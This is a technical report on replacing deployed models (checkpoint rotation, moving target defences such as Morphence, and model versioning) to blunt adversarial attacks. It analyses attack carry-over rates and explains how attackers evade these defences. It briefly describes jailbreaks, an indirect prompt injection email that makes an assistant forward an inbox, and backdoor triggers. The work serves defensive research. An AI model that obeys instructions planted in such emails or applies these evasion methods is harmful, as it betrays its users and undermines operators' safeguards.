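# Checkpoint rotation: replacing deployed AI models to remove known vulnerabilities, and its limits

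## What checkpoint rotation is and why a fixed model invites repeated attack

Checkpoint rotation means replacing a deployed AI model with a different one, on a schedule or when someone finds a weakness, so that attacks found against the old model stop working. A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. An organisation can deploy a checkpoint or train it further. For example, a bank that reads cheques with a neural network rotates checkpoints if it replaces the network with a newly trained one every month.

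Most operators train a model, test it, freeze it and run the same parameters until the next big upgrade. They have good reason to, because training can go wrong and they have already checked how the frozen model behaves. But freezing also gives an attacker time. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, describe the problem for driver-assistance systems. A manufacturer ships the same vision model in every car of a given type. An attacker can buy one car, extract the model from its memory, work out which small stickers make the model misread a road sign, and use those stickers against all the others. The paper proposes that each car train its own new models while its computer is idle, starting from randomly altered copies of the factory's parameters, so that the cars no longer run the model the attacker extracted.

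### The attacks in question

The doctored road sign is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of attack on language models by how the malicious text reaches the model. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for a poison presented as a scene in a novel. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker puts instructions in material the model reads, such as an email with a line telling the user's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In a backdoor attack, someone plants behaviour during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example,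 a vision model might give the attacker's preferred label to any picture containing a small white square.

An attacker's methods depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's parameters, like the person who pulled the model out of the car. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like a visitor to a chatbot's website. The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. If 30 of 100 malicious emails get the assistant to forward the inbox, the rate is 30%. Papers on image classifiers often report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly.

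### Repair and variation, replayed and adaptive attacks

A new checkpoint can resist an old attack because its developer trained it to, or simply because it is different from the old one. Repair means training the next checkpoint to resist a known attack. A developer who learns of the inbox email can write a few thousand similar emails, pair each with the correct response (summarise the message, ignore the instruction) and add them to the next round of training. Training on attacks paired with correct responses is called adversarial training.

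Variation means making the next checkpoint differ from the last so that old attacks fail, without training on those attacks. The retrained cars are an example. The defender doesn't need to have seen an attack for variation to work against it. But variation gives less assurance, because the training doesn't teach the new model to classify any particular doctored sign correctly. The defender is relying on a sticker designed for the old model's parameters to work poorly on the new model.

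An attack made against one model often fails on another, but when it succeeds, this is called transfer. Song and colleagues found that adversarial examples built against the original model still misled a newly trained one between 7% and 17% of the time. For checkpoint rotation, the useful measure is the carry-over rate, the share of attacks that worked on the old checkpoint and still work on its replacement. If 200 stickers fooled last month's model and 20 of them fool this month's, the carry-over rate is 10%.

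That number describes replayed attacks, which were made against an old checkpoint and tried unchanged on a new one, such as last month's email sent to this month's assistant. An adaptive attack is developed against the model and defences now in service, for example by rewriting the email thirty times until this month's assistant obeys it. A fall in the success of replays is real protection against people who only copy attacks from a forum, but it is weak evidence of protection against anyone who can write a new email when the old one fails. Much of the trouble in this field comes from reading replay results as if they measured resistance to adaptive attack, and interpreting the comparison of Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 under old and new attacks depends on this distinction.

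Replacing a model can introduce regressions, which are cases that an older version handled correctly and a newer one gets wrong. For example, a retrained cheque reader might start to read sevens as ones. Many systems include a guardrail, a separate and usually smaller model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs, for example by scanning each email before the assistant reads it. An operator can retrain the guardrail instead and leave the main model unchanged.

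### Other names for the practice

Few researchers use the term "checkpoint rotation". Work that relies on variation is mostly called "moving target defence", some papers use the term "model versioning", and repeated rounds of repair are called "continuous adversarial training".

Moving target defence is the oldest of these names and comes from ordinary computer security, where operating systems have long shuffled the positions of programs in memory so that an exploit aimed at a known address fails. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, a 2011 book chapter by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, concluded that in many cases a defender gains little by reshuffling repeatedly while the program runs, compared with shuffling once. An exploit that does not depend on the shuffled property still works no matter how often the defender reshuffles. Against an attacker who guesses, reshuffling at most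 doubles the expected time to success, because the attacker loses only the ability to rule out wrong guesses.

They found a large benefit only against attacks that assemble a secret piece by piece, and only when changes were frequent. In their worked example, the attacker guesses a four-byte key one byte at a time. Changing the key after every 4 probes instead of every 100 cut the attacker's chances by a factor of about a million. With a change every 50 or 100 probes, the attacker's chance of success soon passed 90%. Both findings apply to AI models. Variation can stop only attacks that depend on what varies, so a weakness that every checkpoint inherits from the same training data may outlast any number of replacements. The benefit of replacement also depends on how fast it happens relative to the attacker's search.

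### Find one mistake, then repeat it

The plainest case for changing a deployed model comes from Ian Goodfellow, who helped develop adversarial training. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) starts from an assumption behind most machine learning, that test inputs are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers on adversarial examples had concentrated on attackers who alter inputs so that they no longer come from that distribution. Goodfellow thought they had neglected attackers who violate independence. Instead of drawing a fresh input each time, an attacker can try ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then keep submitting that one.

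*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) had already named the simplest version the test set attack, because it needs only unaltered examples of the kind used to test the model. The paper's illustration is a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People who presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning posted its failures on Twitter, including ordinary pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone. Such mistakes do little harm. Goodfellow's own example, a detector of faked images that is right 99% of the time, has higher stakes. A propagandist can upload fakes from anonymous accounts until the detector accepts one as real, then spread that one everywhere, with the detector's approval as evidence that it is genuine.

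The arithmetic is short. Let r be the model's error rate on natural inputs and m the number of queries the attacker can make. Finding a mistake takes 1/r tries on average. Every query after that repeats the mistake, so the error rate under attack is

(m − 1/r) / m

Suppose a classifier gets 2% of inputs wrong (r = 0.02) and an attacker submits 10,000 inputs (m = 10,000). The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and can then repeat it, which raises the error rate to 99.5%. As m grows, the error rate approaches 100% for any r above zero, which is why Goodfellow calls a fixed model a "sitting duck".

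Goodfellow finds that none of the usual remedies stops the attack while the model stays fixed. Adversarial training generally does not lower r, and often raises it. Randomizing the answers helps somewhat because a mistake no longer repeats reliably, but an attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more often than right and keep using it. Letting the model decline to answer lowers r, but not to zero. The attack is weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. As a rough guide, Goodfellow divides r by the number of possible answers, so with ten categories the 50 tries become 500, and for a system that transcribes whole sentences the search is hardly worth starting.

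Goodfellow contrasts the fixed model with a changing toy model, which remembers every input it has seen and refuses to classify any of them twice. An attacker then gains nothing by repeating a successful input, and the error rate under attack falls back to r or below. Goodfellow does not recommend using this model, because it would refuse the second copy of a legitimate email sent to two people, and an attacker could get past it by adding a little noise to each copy. He uses it to prove that a changing model can provide a defense that no fixed model can.

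### How often the model would have to change

Goodfellow does not work out a schedule for replacing models. The calculation that follows and all the figures in this subsection are this report's own.

Suppose the operator replaces the model after every N of the attacker's queries, each new model has the same natural error rate r, and no mistake carries over. The attacker then starts the search afresh with every model. The j-th query to a given model produces an error unless all j independent draws would have come out right, so its chance of being an error is 1 − (1−r)^j. Averaging over the N queries in the model's life gives an expected error rate of

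1 − (1−r)(1 − (1−r)^N) / (rN)

For r = 0.02 the results are as follows.

| Attacker's queries before replacement (N) | Expected error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% |

Rotation works here only if it is fast. A model that stays in place for 1,000 of the attacker's queries might be little better than a permanent one. The Morphence system uses this kind of limit, replacing its image classifiers after a set number of queries. A large public service can't achieve N = 50 unless the operator also limits how many queries each person can make and stops one person from posing as many people.

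The calculation also shows that replacing the model does not change the average wait for the first mistake. It remains 50 queries, because a new model with the same r is just as easy to search as the old one. Replacement limits how many times an attacker can reuse a mistake. This helps a lot against a spammer, who profits by sending the same message a million times, but not against someone who needs only one answer.

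The assumption that no mistake carries over is also generous. Suppose an attacker has a large stock of inputs that fooled earlier models, and each independently has a 10% chance of fooling the next one, which is within the range that Song and colleagues measured. By trying these inputs first, the attacker finds a mistake in about 10 tries instead of 50, and the expected error rate at N = 50 rises from 38% to 82%. Even a low carry-over rate can therefore undo most of the benefit of rotation if it is well above the success rate of new guesses.

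### Goodfellow's reservations

Goodfellow presents no experiments on realistic systems and describes the article as a direction for research. He is fairly confident that a successful defence will have to involve a changing model, but doubts that change alone will be enough. He compares robustness to a logical AND, because performance under attack stays near zero unless several conditions are all met. A researcher might therefore add a changing model to a system, measure no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the idea is useless. The other measures Goodfellow proposes are refusing doubtful inputs, asking humans for labels when something looks suspicious, and limiting the number of queries.

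He also takes seriously operators' reason for freezing models, which is that training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model. An operator can evaluate one fixed model thoroughly before release, but cannot verify in advance that a training procedure will keep producing good models indefinitely. Each rotation therefore needs its own round of testing, which sets a minimum for N that the arithmetic above does not include.

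An attacker who holds a full copy of the model can search it for mistakes offline, so the real attack succeeds from the first query. The toy model with a memory is just as vulnerable, because the attacker can collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and present each one once. Goodfellow hopes for defences that update the deployed model unpredictably, so that a stolen copy stops matching it. Song and colleagues have the same hope for cars that retrain themselves.

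### Fewer errors, or a model that moves

Gilmer and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the test set attack. If an attacker can succeed by waiting for an ordinary mistake, defenders should reduce mistakes, both on natural inputs and on a wide range of noisy and distorted ones. They noticed that many published defences against adversarial examples increase the error rate on normal data, and argued that these defences leave a system more exposed to the simplest attack. They reasoned that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack.

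Goodfellow co-authored that paper but dissented in a subsection under his own name. He wrote that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, shared by many models and reliably repeatable, and that their volume is mostly irrelevant. As an example, he pointed to a well-known attack that computes a single step from the model's gradients. The inputs it produces have zero volume in the mathematical sense, yet they fool most undefended models. In the 2019 article, he wrote that a fixed classifier would need r of about 1 in 10,000 to keep the error rate under attack to 5% over 10,000 queries. He thinks many tasks contain more real ambiguity than that.

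His formula underestimates the fixed classifier's error rate at that point, because it uses the average length of the search and ignores attackers who succeed early by luck. By the exact expression given above (again this author's arithmetic), r = 1 in 10,000 leaves an expected error rate of 37%, and reaching 5% takes an r of about 1 in 100,000. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that, on one artificial dataset, a powerful adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate was below 1 in 100 million.

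So Goodfellow seems right that lowering r cannot be the whole defence of a model that stays in service for long. But lowering r, as his opponents advise, still helps once the model rotates. When r is small, the expected error rate depends almost entirely on the product of r and N, so halving r helps about as much as replacing the model twice as often. For example, the expected error rate is 37% when r = 0.01 and N = 100, and 38% when r = 0.02 and N = 50. An operator who finds frequent replacement expensive can improve accuracy instead, and a rotation scheme that makes each model less accurate loses part of its benefit.

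### Models that change while they run

The most literal response to Goodfellow's call was a family of defences that adjust the model, or clean up its input, at the moment of use. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called dent. For each batch of images, dent makes a few quick updates to a small subset of the model's parameters, those in its normalisation layers, to make the model's predictions more confident. It can also adjust how much it blurs the input. It resets before the next batch. The idea was that each time an attacker adjusts an image, the model adjusts in response, so the attacker "never hits the same defense twice". Against AutoAttack, a standard suite of automated attacks, dent raised the robust accuracy of one strong, adversarially trained classifier from 59.5% to 82.3% on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs.

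Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, removed most of this gain by attacking dent with knowledge of how it works. One of their most effective methods was simply to ignore the updates, build images that the underlying frozen model would misclassify with high confidence, and submit those. On their sample of 1,000 images, the same classifier with dent scored 80.1% when AutoAttack targeted the model as dent updated it, and 58.4% against the new images. Without dent it scored 57.3%. Across the seven classifiers they tried, dent's advantage was less than 3 percentage points, and for one it was slightly negative. Dent always starts from the same checkpoint and does not move far from it, so it is not too surprising that attacks on the checkpoint transfer.

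In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine adaptive defences other than dent, using attacks fitted to each. None significantly improved on a fixed model, and four weakened the model they were meant to protect. In the worst case, a reported robust accuracy of 51% fell to under 4%. The defences also took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the fixed model. Evan Shelhamer, one of dent's creators, co-wrote the paper, and he and his colleagues still regard the approach as promising. Defences that switch among several prepared configurations have had similar trouble. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested several such malware detectors using repeated queries and attacks transferred from other models. They report that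 in some cases more than 90% of their disguised malware got through.

One contrary result from Chen and colleagues is also the closest to checkpoint rotation. Instead of making small adjustments, they used adversarial training to build a new model from scratch, making random choices only after the attacker had committed to a set of images. To make the test hard, they had the attacker train ten such models and build images meant to fool all of them. Robust accuracy still rose from the fixed model's 45.29% to 54.12% on CIFAR-10, and from 86.61% to 94.27% on handwritten digits, which they call somewhat surprising. The improvement held against every attack they tried, though they leave stronger ones to future work. The method also requires a full training run for each set of test images, and the new model still misclassified 46% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

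Only some of the newer work on adapting models at the moment of use tests defences against attackers who adjust to them. *ATAC* (2025) tests its method for correcting the predictions of the image-and-text model CLIP against two attacks designed to defeat it, both with full knowledge of its settings. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests only attacks transferred from another model. It leaves adaptive attacks to future work, correctly noting that they are much harder to do properly and need tailoring to each defence. Its robustness figures therefore cover only attackers who never adjust to the defence.

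## Morphence, a system that replaces its image classifiers after a set number of queries

Morphence replaces its checkpoints, unlike the defences that adjust one checkpoint at the moment of use. It is an image classifier made up of a pool of models, ten in the main tests (Amich and Eshete, 2021). After a set number of queries, the system replaces the whole pool with another that the operator has prepared in advance. Amich and Eshete built it in response to Goodfellow's argument about fixed models, and they measured how many old attacks still worked after a replacement.

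Three earlier systems also used pools of models. fMTD, which Song and colleagues designed for cars, replaces its models only in idle time and takes a majority vote among them. MTDeep keeps a few networks with different architectures and uses game theory to decide which one to use. EI-MTD does much the same on small devices, with models trained to imitate a larger one in the cloud. Amich and Eshete wanted a pool that could change without waiting for idle time and that included some adversarially trained models.

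### Building a pool

The operator starts with one accurate base model, copies it n times and adds random noise to the parameters of each copy. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, so most parameters change a little and a few change a lot. More noise makes the copies differ more but also makes them less accurate, and no formula gives the maximum a model can tolerate. Amich and Eshete found by trial that a noise scale of 0.1 worked for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 0.05 worked for CIFAR-10.

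Next, the operator retrains every copy to recover the lost accuracy. Each copy gets its own version of the training images, for example all rotated or shifted by a randomly chosen amount, because copies retrained on identical data would become more like the base model again. If a copy's accuracy stays more than a set margin below the base model's, the operator starts that copy again with less noise.

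Finally, the operator gives some of the copies adversarial training, 5 of the 10 on MNIST and 8 or 9 of the 10 on CIFAR-10, so Morphence combines variation with a form of repair. The operator doesn't give it to every copy because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training cut a single CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 83.6% to 75.4%, whereas Morphence with nine adversarially trained models out of ten scored 82.7%. Mixing the two kinds of model also made the pool more varied. In tests with pools of four, attacks transferred between models least often when two or three had adversarial training, and more often when all four did.

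### Choosing which model answers

In the first version, every model in the pool classifies the image, and the system returns the most confident model's answer. Amich and Eshete expected the hardened models to be more confident on attacked images and the other models to be more confident on ordinary images.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) reports that on CIFAR-10, the first version of Morphence sent 91% of ordinary images to unhardened models, as intended. But it also sent those models nearly all the images altered by PGD, an attack that repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the model's error. The system classified only about 10% of the PGD images correctly.

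Morphence-2.0 therefore puts a detector in front of the pool. The detector measures how far an image lies from the training data, and the operator sets a threshold that a chosen share of ordinary images, such as 95%, fall below. Images beyond the threshold go to the most confident hardened model, and the rest to the most confident unhardened one. With the threshold at 95%, accuracy on the PGD images rose to 28%. Lowering it to 90% raised that accuracy to 52%, but it also sent more of the ordinary images to hardened models, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.3% to 79.4%.

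In both versions the operator adds the noise once, when building the pool. The same image therefore gets the same answer, even if it is wrong, until the operator retires the pool.

### Old attacks on new pools

To test the effect of replacing models, Amich and Eshete built five pools of ten models and limited each pool to 1,000 queries. They attacked the first pool with SPSA, a black-box method that submits many slightly different versions of an image and uses the classifier's answers to work out which changes push it towards a mistake. They then submitted the resulting images, unchanged, to pools 2 to 5.

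On MNIST, about 87% of the attacks that had fooled pool 1 failed on the later pools, but on CIFAR-10 only about 21% did. The second paper repeats both figures.

Amich and Eshete attribute the CIFAR-10 result to how easily SPSA images transfer from one pool to another. That nearly restates the result, but their other measurements help a little. In pools of four models without adversarial training, an SPSA image that fooled one model also fooled another 40% of the time on MNIST and 78% of the time on CIFAR-10. Giving each copy its own transformed data reduced these rates only modestly, from 52% and 84% with identical data. They also point out that the MNIST base model is far more accurate to begin with and that adversarial training works better on MNIST. They note that the field still lacks a rigorous explanation of why attacks transfer at all.

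The 78% between models in one CIFAR-10 pool is close to the 79% between pools. The two tests used different settings, so the match may be partly luck, but it is to be expected because every pool descends from the same base model. A model in pool 2 is related to a model in pool 1 much as two models in the same pool are related to each other. The differences also do not build up over time. Pool 5 is another set of noisy copies of the original, no further from pool 1 than pool 2 was, so an attacker has good reason to keep successful attacks and try them again.

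Sharing a source can weaken language models too. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured how well pools of models jointly resist jailbreaks, and found that distillation, which trains models to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, made a pool of six models less robust.

Song and colleagues found a much lower rate on CIFAR-10, where 17% of attacks carried over. They tested a newly trained model instead of a noisy copy, which may account for some of the difference. They also used attacks that make the smallest change needed to fool the base model, and they found that larger changes carry over more often. Because the rate depends on the pair of models and the attack method, an operator can't rely on one measured on another system.

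The evidence for the 87% MNIST figure is also limited. In the main tests, Morphence correctly classified 97.8% of the digits that SPSA had altered, so only about 22 in every 1,000 attacks worked. If pool 1 did about as well in the renewal experiment, the 87% is based on a small number of images. Many more attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10, and most of those still worked after the pool was replaced.

### What carry-over does to the error rate

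These rates can go into the earlier calculation for a model with a limited life. Suppose an attacker already holds one input that fooled the previous version. With probability c, the carry-over rate, it fools the new version too, and the attacker can repeat it from the first query to the last. Otherwise the attacker has to search afresh, and the expected error rate is E, the value without carry-over. Ignoring the one query spent on testing the old input, the expected error rate is roughly

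c + (1 − c)E

For a natural error rate of r = 0.02 the results are as follows, where N is again the attacker's queries before replacement.

| N | No carry-over | c = 0.13 (MNIST) | c = 0.79 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 22% | 81% |
| 100 | 57% | 63% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 96% | 99% |

This calculation is only an illustration. Amich and Eshete do not make it, and neither of their classifiers has the 2% error rate it assumes. Their carry-over rates also come from SPSA images, while the calculation concerns an attacker who looks for ordinary mistakes. The attacker's success rate never falls below the carry-over rate, c, so at a carry-over rate of 79% the attacker still succeeds about four times in five even if the model is replaced after every ten queries. At 13%, fast replacement helps, at least against an attacker with a single old mistake. If each mistake survives or fails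 independently, an attacker with five of them has an even chance that at least one still works.

Morphence replaces its models much more slowly than the table's first row assumes. With r at about 1%, as on MNIST, and a budget of 1,000 queries, an attacker who makes all the queries gets an expected error rate of about 90% even if nothing carries over. On CIFAR-10, where the system misclassifies more than 15% of ordinary images, the figure is above 99%.

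The budget counts everyone's queries, though, which helps the defender. If the attacker sends only one query in a hundred, N is 10, and the expected error rate on MNIST drops to about 5% without carry-over and about 17% with it. A busy service would therefore give each attacker less time with each pool, provided the operator can build pools fast enough.

### How fast the operator can build pools

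Amich and Eshete require that the stock of finished pools never be empty when a replacement falls due. They write the condition as

K × Qmax × Tq > Tn

where K is the number of pools in stock, Qmax the number of queries each pool may answer, Tq the time per query and Tn the time it takes to build a pool. The left side is how long the stock will last. A lower Qmax means faster rotation, so they recommend the smallest value that the condition allows, which is Tn / (K × Tq) rounded up to a whole number.

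A stock of pools built in advance lets an operator rotate faster than new pools can be built, but only until the stock runs out. Suppose a pool takes 60 minutes to build and lasts 15 minutes in service, and the operator starts with five. The stock lasts 75 minutes, which is longer than the 60 needed to build a new pool, so the condition holds. The first new pool is ready after an hour and extends the service to minute 90, but the next won't be ready until minute 120. For the 30 minutes in between, the operator must either keep an expired pool in service or stop answering queries.

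In the long run, pools can't retire faster than they arrive. An operator who builds one at a time needs

Qmax × Tq ≥ Tn

so each pool must last as long as its successor takes to build. Building B pools in parallel divides the right side by B, and in the example four builders would sustain the 15-minute rotation. The original condition leads to the same place if the operator recalculates Qmax as the stock shrinks, which Amich and Eshete allow for: when K falls to 1, the formula gives Tn / Tq. For a service that answers many queries at once, Tq has to be the average gap between answers and not the time that one answer takes, which makes the limit tighter still.

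The Morphence experiment did not test any of this, because the researchers built all five pools before the first query. Song and colleagues did time retraining, and found that 20 road-sign models took about 45 minutes on a small computer of the kind a car might carry. A camera that classifies ten images a second would classify 27,000 in that time, hundreds of times the 50 or 100 queries at which the calculation starts to look tolerable. Speed is less urgent in their setting because the attacker never queries the car. It matters more for a public service that an attacker can query at will.

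The usual way to save training time is to start from a lightly altered copy of an existing model, but this makes the new models less different. Song and colleagues needed 11 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data when they started from a copy with a little noise added, 18 with more noise, and 44 when they trained from scratch. Amich and Eshete found that attacks generally transfer less between copies as the noise increases, so the quickest replacement to make is likely to stop the fewest old attacks. A larger pool of models offers more variety but also takes longer to build.

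### Who attacked what

The first paper's most impressive results are against C&W, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that will make a model err. On MNIST, C&W reduced the accuracy of a fixed, adversarially trained model to zero, while Morphence still classified 97.75% of the images correctly. The attacker had access to the base model but not to the pool of models in service, so the test measures how well attacks transfer from the base model to its descendants, although Amich and Eshete describe it as white-box. The fixed model's score of zero suggests that it faced attacks built for its own parameters.

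Another test in the same paper was fairer because both defences faced attacks made on a substitute model. The attacker had only black-box access and used the system's answers to train a copy of it, then ran C&W on the copy, and Morphence's lead almost disappeared.

| Accuracy under C&W | Fixed model with adversarial training | Morphence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box test | 0.0% | 97.75% |
| MNIST, attack made on a copy | 98.63% | 98.82% |
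| CIFAR-10, white-box test | 1.34% | 44.50% |
| CIFAR-10, attack made on a copy | 54.72% | 58.12% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are for pools with eight hardened models. Neither paper reports an attack that uses the parameters of the deployed pool, such as a search for one image that fools all ten models. In the second paper, the attacks that require parameters again use those of the base model, so they do not show how well the new detector would detect images designed to evade it.

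SPSA did query the deployed pool, so it is the most relevant attack in either paper. The renewal experiment gave it an advantage by allowing more queries than a pool's entire budget. The listed settings, ten steps with 128 trial images each, require about 1,280 queries for a single altered image. An operator who counted those queries would have replaced the pool before the attacker finished. But SPSA is a general-purpose method, and nobody adjusted it for the budget or the routing. Tests of attacks adapted in this way are still scarce, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes adaptive attacks in black-box settings as "largely underexplored".

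Rashid and Such came closer to that test when they tried the 2021 version of Morphence on malware detection. They first showed that an attacker can discover the query budget. They submitted one input thousands of times, noted when the answer changed, and estimated that the models were replaced after about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish searching for a disguised program that evades detection before the next replacement. Most of the defences they tested were evaded in fewer than 100 to 150 queries on average. Once a disguised program got past Morphence, it did so again in all 100 repeated attempts.

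Morphence did better than most rivals in some of these tests. On a set of Windows programs, where the attacker could add features to the malware but not remove any, only about 1% of attacks transferred from substitute models succeeded. Attackers who queried the system directly still succeeded on the same programs. These malware detectors use yes-or-no features, each of which can change the result considerably, so an attack on an image classifier may need many more queries.

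The older pool systems fared worse because their behaviour hardly changed. MTDeep's optimiser chose a single model for every query, and the later version of fMTD, which replaces models only when idle, gave almost constant answers. Rashid and Such advise operators to assume that attackers will learn the settings, and to trigger replacement by time or at random instead of by users' queries alone. Relying on queries alone also lets an attacker send junk queries until the replacements run out.

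### Pools after Morphence

*DYNAMITE* (2025) later applied the routing idea to network intrusion detection, choosing from a pool of nine defences for each input.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) tests a pool of models that the operator keeps updating, so its results are more directly relevant to replacement. The attacker sends a grid's operator false meter readings, disguised so that a neural network will not detect them. The models learn from different datasets and judge each set of readings together. In simulations, the pool alone detected up to 94.2% of the disguised attacks, which Chen et al. considered too few for the resources needed to build the models.

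Detection rose above 99% when the grid itself also changed, and updating the models took far fewer resources. Devices on the transmission lines alter the lines' reactance, which affects how power flows, and the operator retrains the detectors to match. An attacker's readings have to fit the physics of the grid as well as fool the detectors, so knowledge of the old grid goes out of date along with knowledge of the old models. Morphence can rotate or shift its training images, but the digits and photographs it must classify stay the same, and its models keep making many of the same mistakes.

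## Making a new version resist attacks prepared on an old one

Morphence's pools, made with noise and a little retraining, were too similar on CIFAR-10, so a defender may want to build in differences between versions deliberately. A group at the University of Chicago has tried this for image classifiers. When an attacker breaches the server and copies the model, the owner has to replace it with a different one, often without being able to collect new training data. One dataset the group uses, about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, took 20 years to gather.

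### Training on irrelevant images

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, trained each version on the usual images plus some that have nothing to do with the task. For example, the owner of a classifier for ten kinds of object can add photographs of stop signs labelled "cat" to the training data, then use a different kind of irrelevant image for the cat class in the next version. An image generator produces a separate set for each class, and the owner keeps these sets secret, which is why they are called "hidden data". Training on them shifts the model's decision boundaries differently in each version and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

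On their own, these shifts did little. Altered images built on the leaked version still fooled the next one 86.6% of the time on average. Most of the protection came from a filter that runs every input through the new version and all the leaked ones. If the new version gives input x the label y, the filter computes

Δ(x) = max over leaked versions j of [loss of the new version on (x, y) − loss of version j on (x, y)]

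The loss is low when a model assigns a high probability to the label y. An ordinary photograph has a similar loss on every version, so Δ is near zero. An attacker's image has a much lower loss on the leaked model it was tuned on than on the new one, so Δ is large and the filter rejects the image.

Shan and colleagues set the filter so that it also rejected 5% of ordinary images. It caught more than 99% of attacks after one breach, but only 81% on CIFAR-10 after seven, because attack images tuned on many versions at once are less closely fitted to any one of them. The researchers counted a service as recovered if at most 20% of attacks succeeded. By that standard, the system survived 7 to 11 breaches, depending on the task and the attack. They also tried seven attacks designed to evade the filter, and most reduced the number of breaches survived by less than one. An attacker who used the leaked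 models to build imitation versions did better, reducing the number on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4. The filter also slowed the service, from 5 milliseconds per answer to 35 after seven breaches.

### Holding one old version, or all of them

A filter that catches old attacks does not make the new model any harder to fool. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, wanted versions that would resist the attacks themselves, and they defined two measures of success. Directional transfer, written

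AT(M₁ → M₂)

is the share of attacks built on version M₁ that also fool version M₂. They count only attacks that worked on the old version, so this is the carry-over rate under another name. Compound transfer, written

AT({M₁, …, Mᵢ} → Mᵢ₊₁)

is the share of attacks built with all the earlier versions in hand that also fool the new one.

Compound attacks, which use several leaked models at once, are harder to resist. Images built to fool one leaked model often exploit peculiarities that the next model lacks. An attacker with seven leaked models can look for a single image that fools them all. Such an image has to exploit something the seven share, and an eighth model trained on the same photographs probably shares it too. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, more than 90% of the images built this way fooled every earlier version.

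### Choosing the hidden data

The easiest way to get a different model is to start training from different random parameters or present the training images in a different order. Ding and colleagues argue that neither helps much, because models trained on the same images tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Song and colleagues found that few attacks carried over to newly trained models, but this may not contradict that argument, because their attacks made only the smallest change needed to fool the original model.

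To find out what would help, Ding and colleagues analysed a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes of points with the straight line that leaves the widest gap between them. The data alone determine that line, so retraining from a new random start gives the same line. An attacker who wants negative points to pass as positive can use only those that fall on the positive side of the line. These points make up what the paper calls the attackable region. Adding one hidden point to the positive class tilts the line. By using hidden points that tilt the line in opposite directions for versions 1 and 2, the owner can keep the two attackable regions from overlapping, so that no attack on version 1 works on version 2.

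Two hidden points picked at random have an even chance of tilting the line the same way, so Ding and colleagues choose them deliberately. This works less well as the number of versions grows. In their example, the formula in the paper's appendix gives an upper bound on compound transfer of zero with two versions, 17% with four, 32% with six and 37% with eight.

The procedure is less direct for a neural network. The owner first trains an ordinary model and examines its features, the numbers that summarise each image inside the network. The owner then picks a point slightly beyond the edge of the class they want to protect and alters 2,000 generated images until the ordinary model gives them features close to that point. The owner labels these hidden images as the protected class and trains a new model from scratch on them and the real images together. The owner uses a single point because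 images scattered over many points might push the boundary in different directions, cancelling out their effects.

No formula predicts which points will give good versions, and a new point's distance from the old ones had no meaningful correlation with transfer. So the owner trains a pool of 50 candidates. After each leak, the owner attacks the remaining candidates with images built on all the leaked versions and deploys the candidate that those images fool least often.

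### How long the sequence lasts

Ding and colleagues built sequences of eight versions for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, skin lesions (seven types of skin cancer) and photographs of 1,283 people's faces. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and the faces, and rose slightly on the skin lesions. Directional transfer averaged 19% on CIFAR-10, 13% on the skin lesions and 2% on the faces. An attacker with only one old version therefore gains little from it.

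Compound attacks did much better. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for attacks made with PGD, with and without the filter from the earlier paper.

| Version in service | Leaked versions the attacker holds | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 3 | 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 5 | 4 | 51% | 20% |
| 6 | 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 7 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
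| 8 | 7 | 75% | 22% |

By the earlier paper's 20% standard, a model can recover from one leak with the chosen hidden data alone, and from four when the filter is added. An attacker who submits only images that fooled every earlier version does slightly better, with 84% success against version 8 without the filter.

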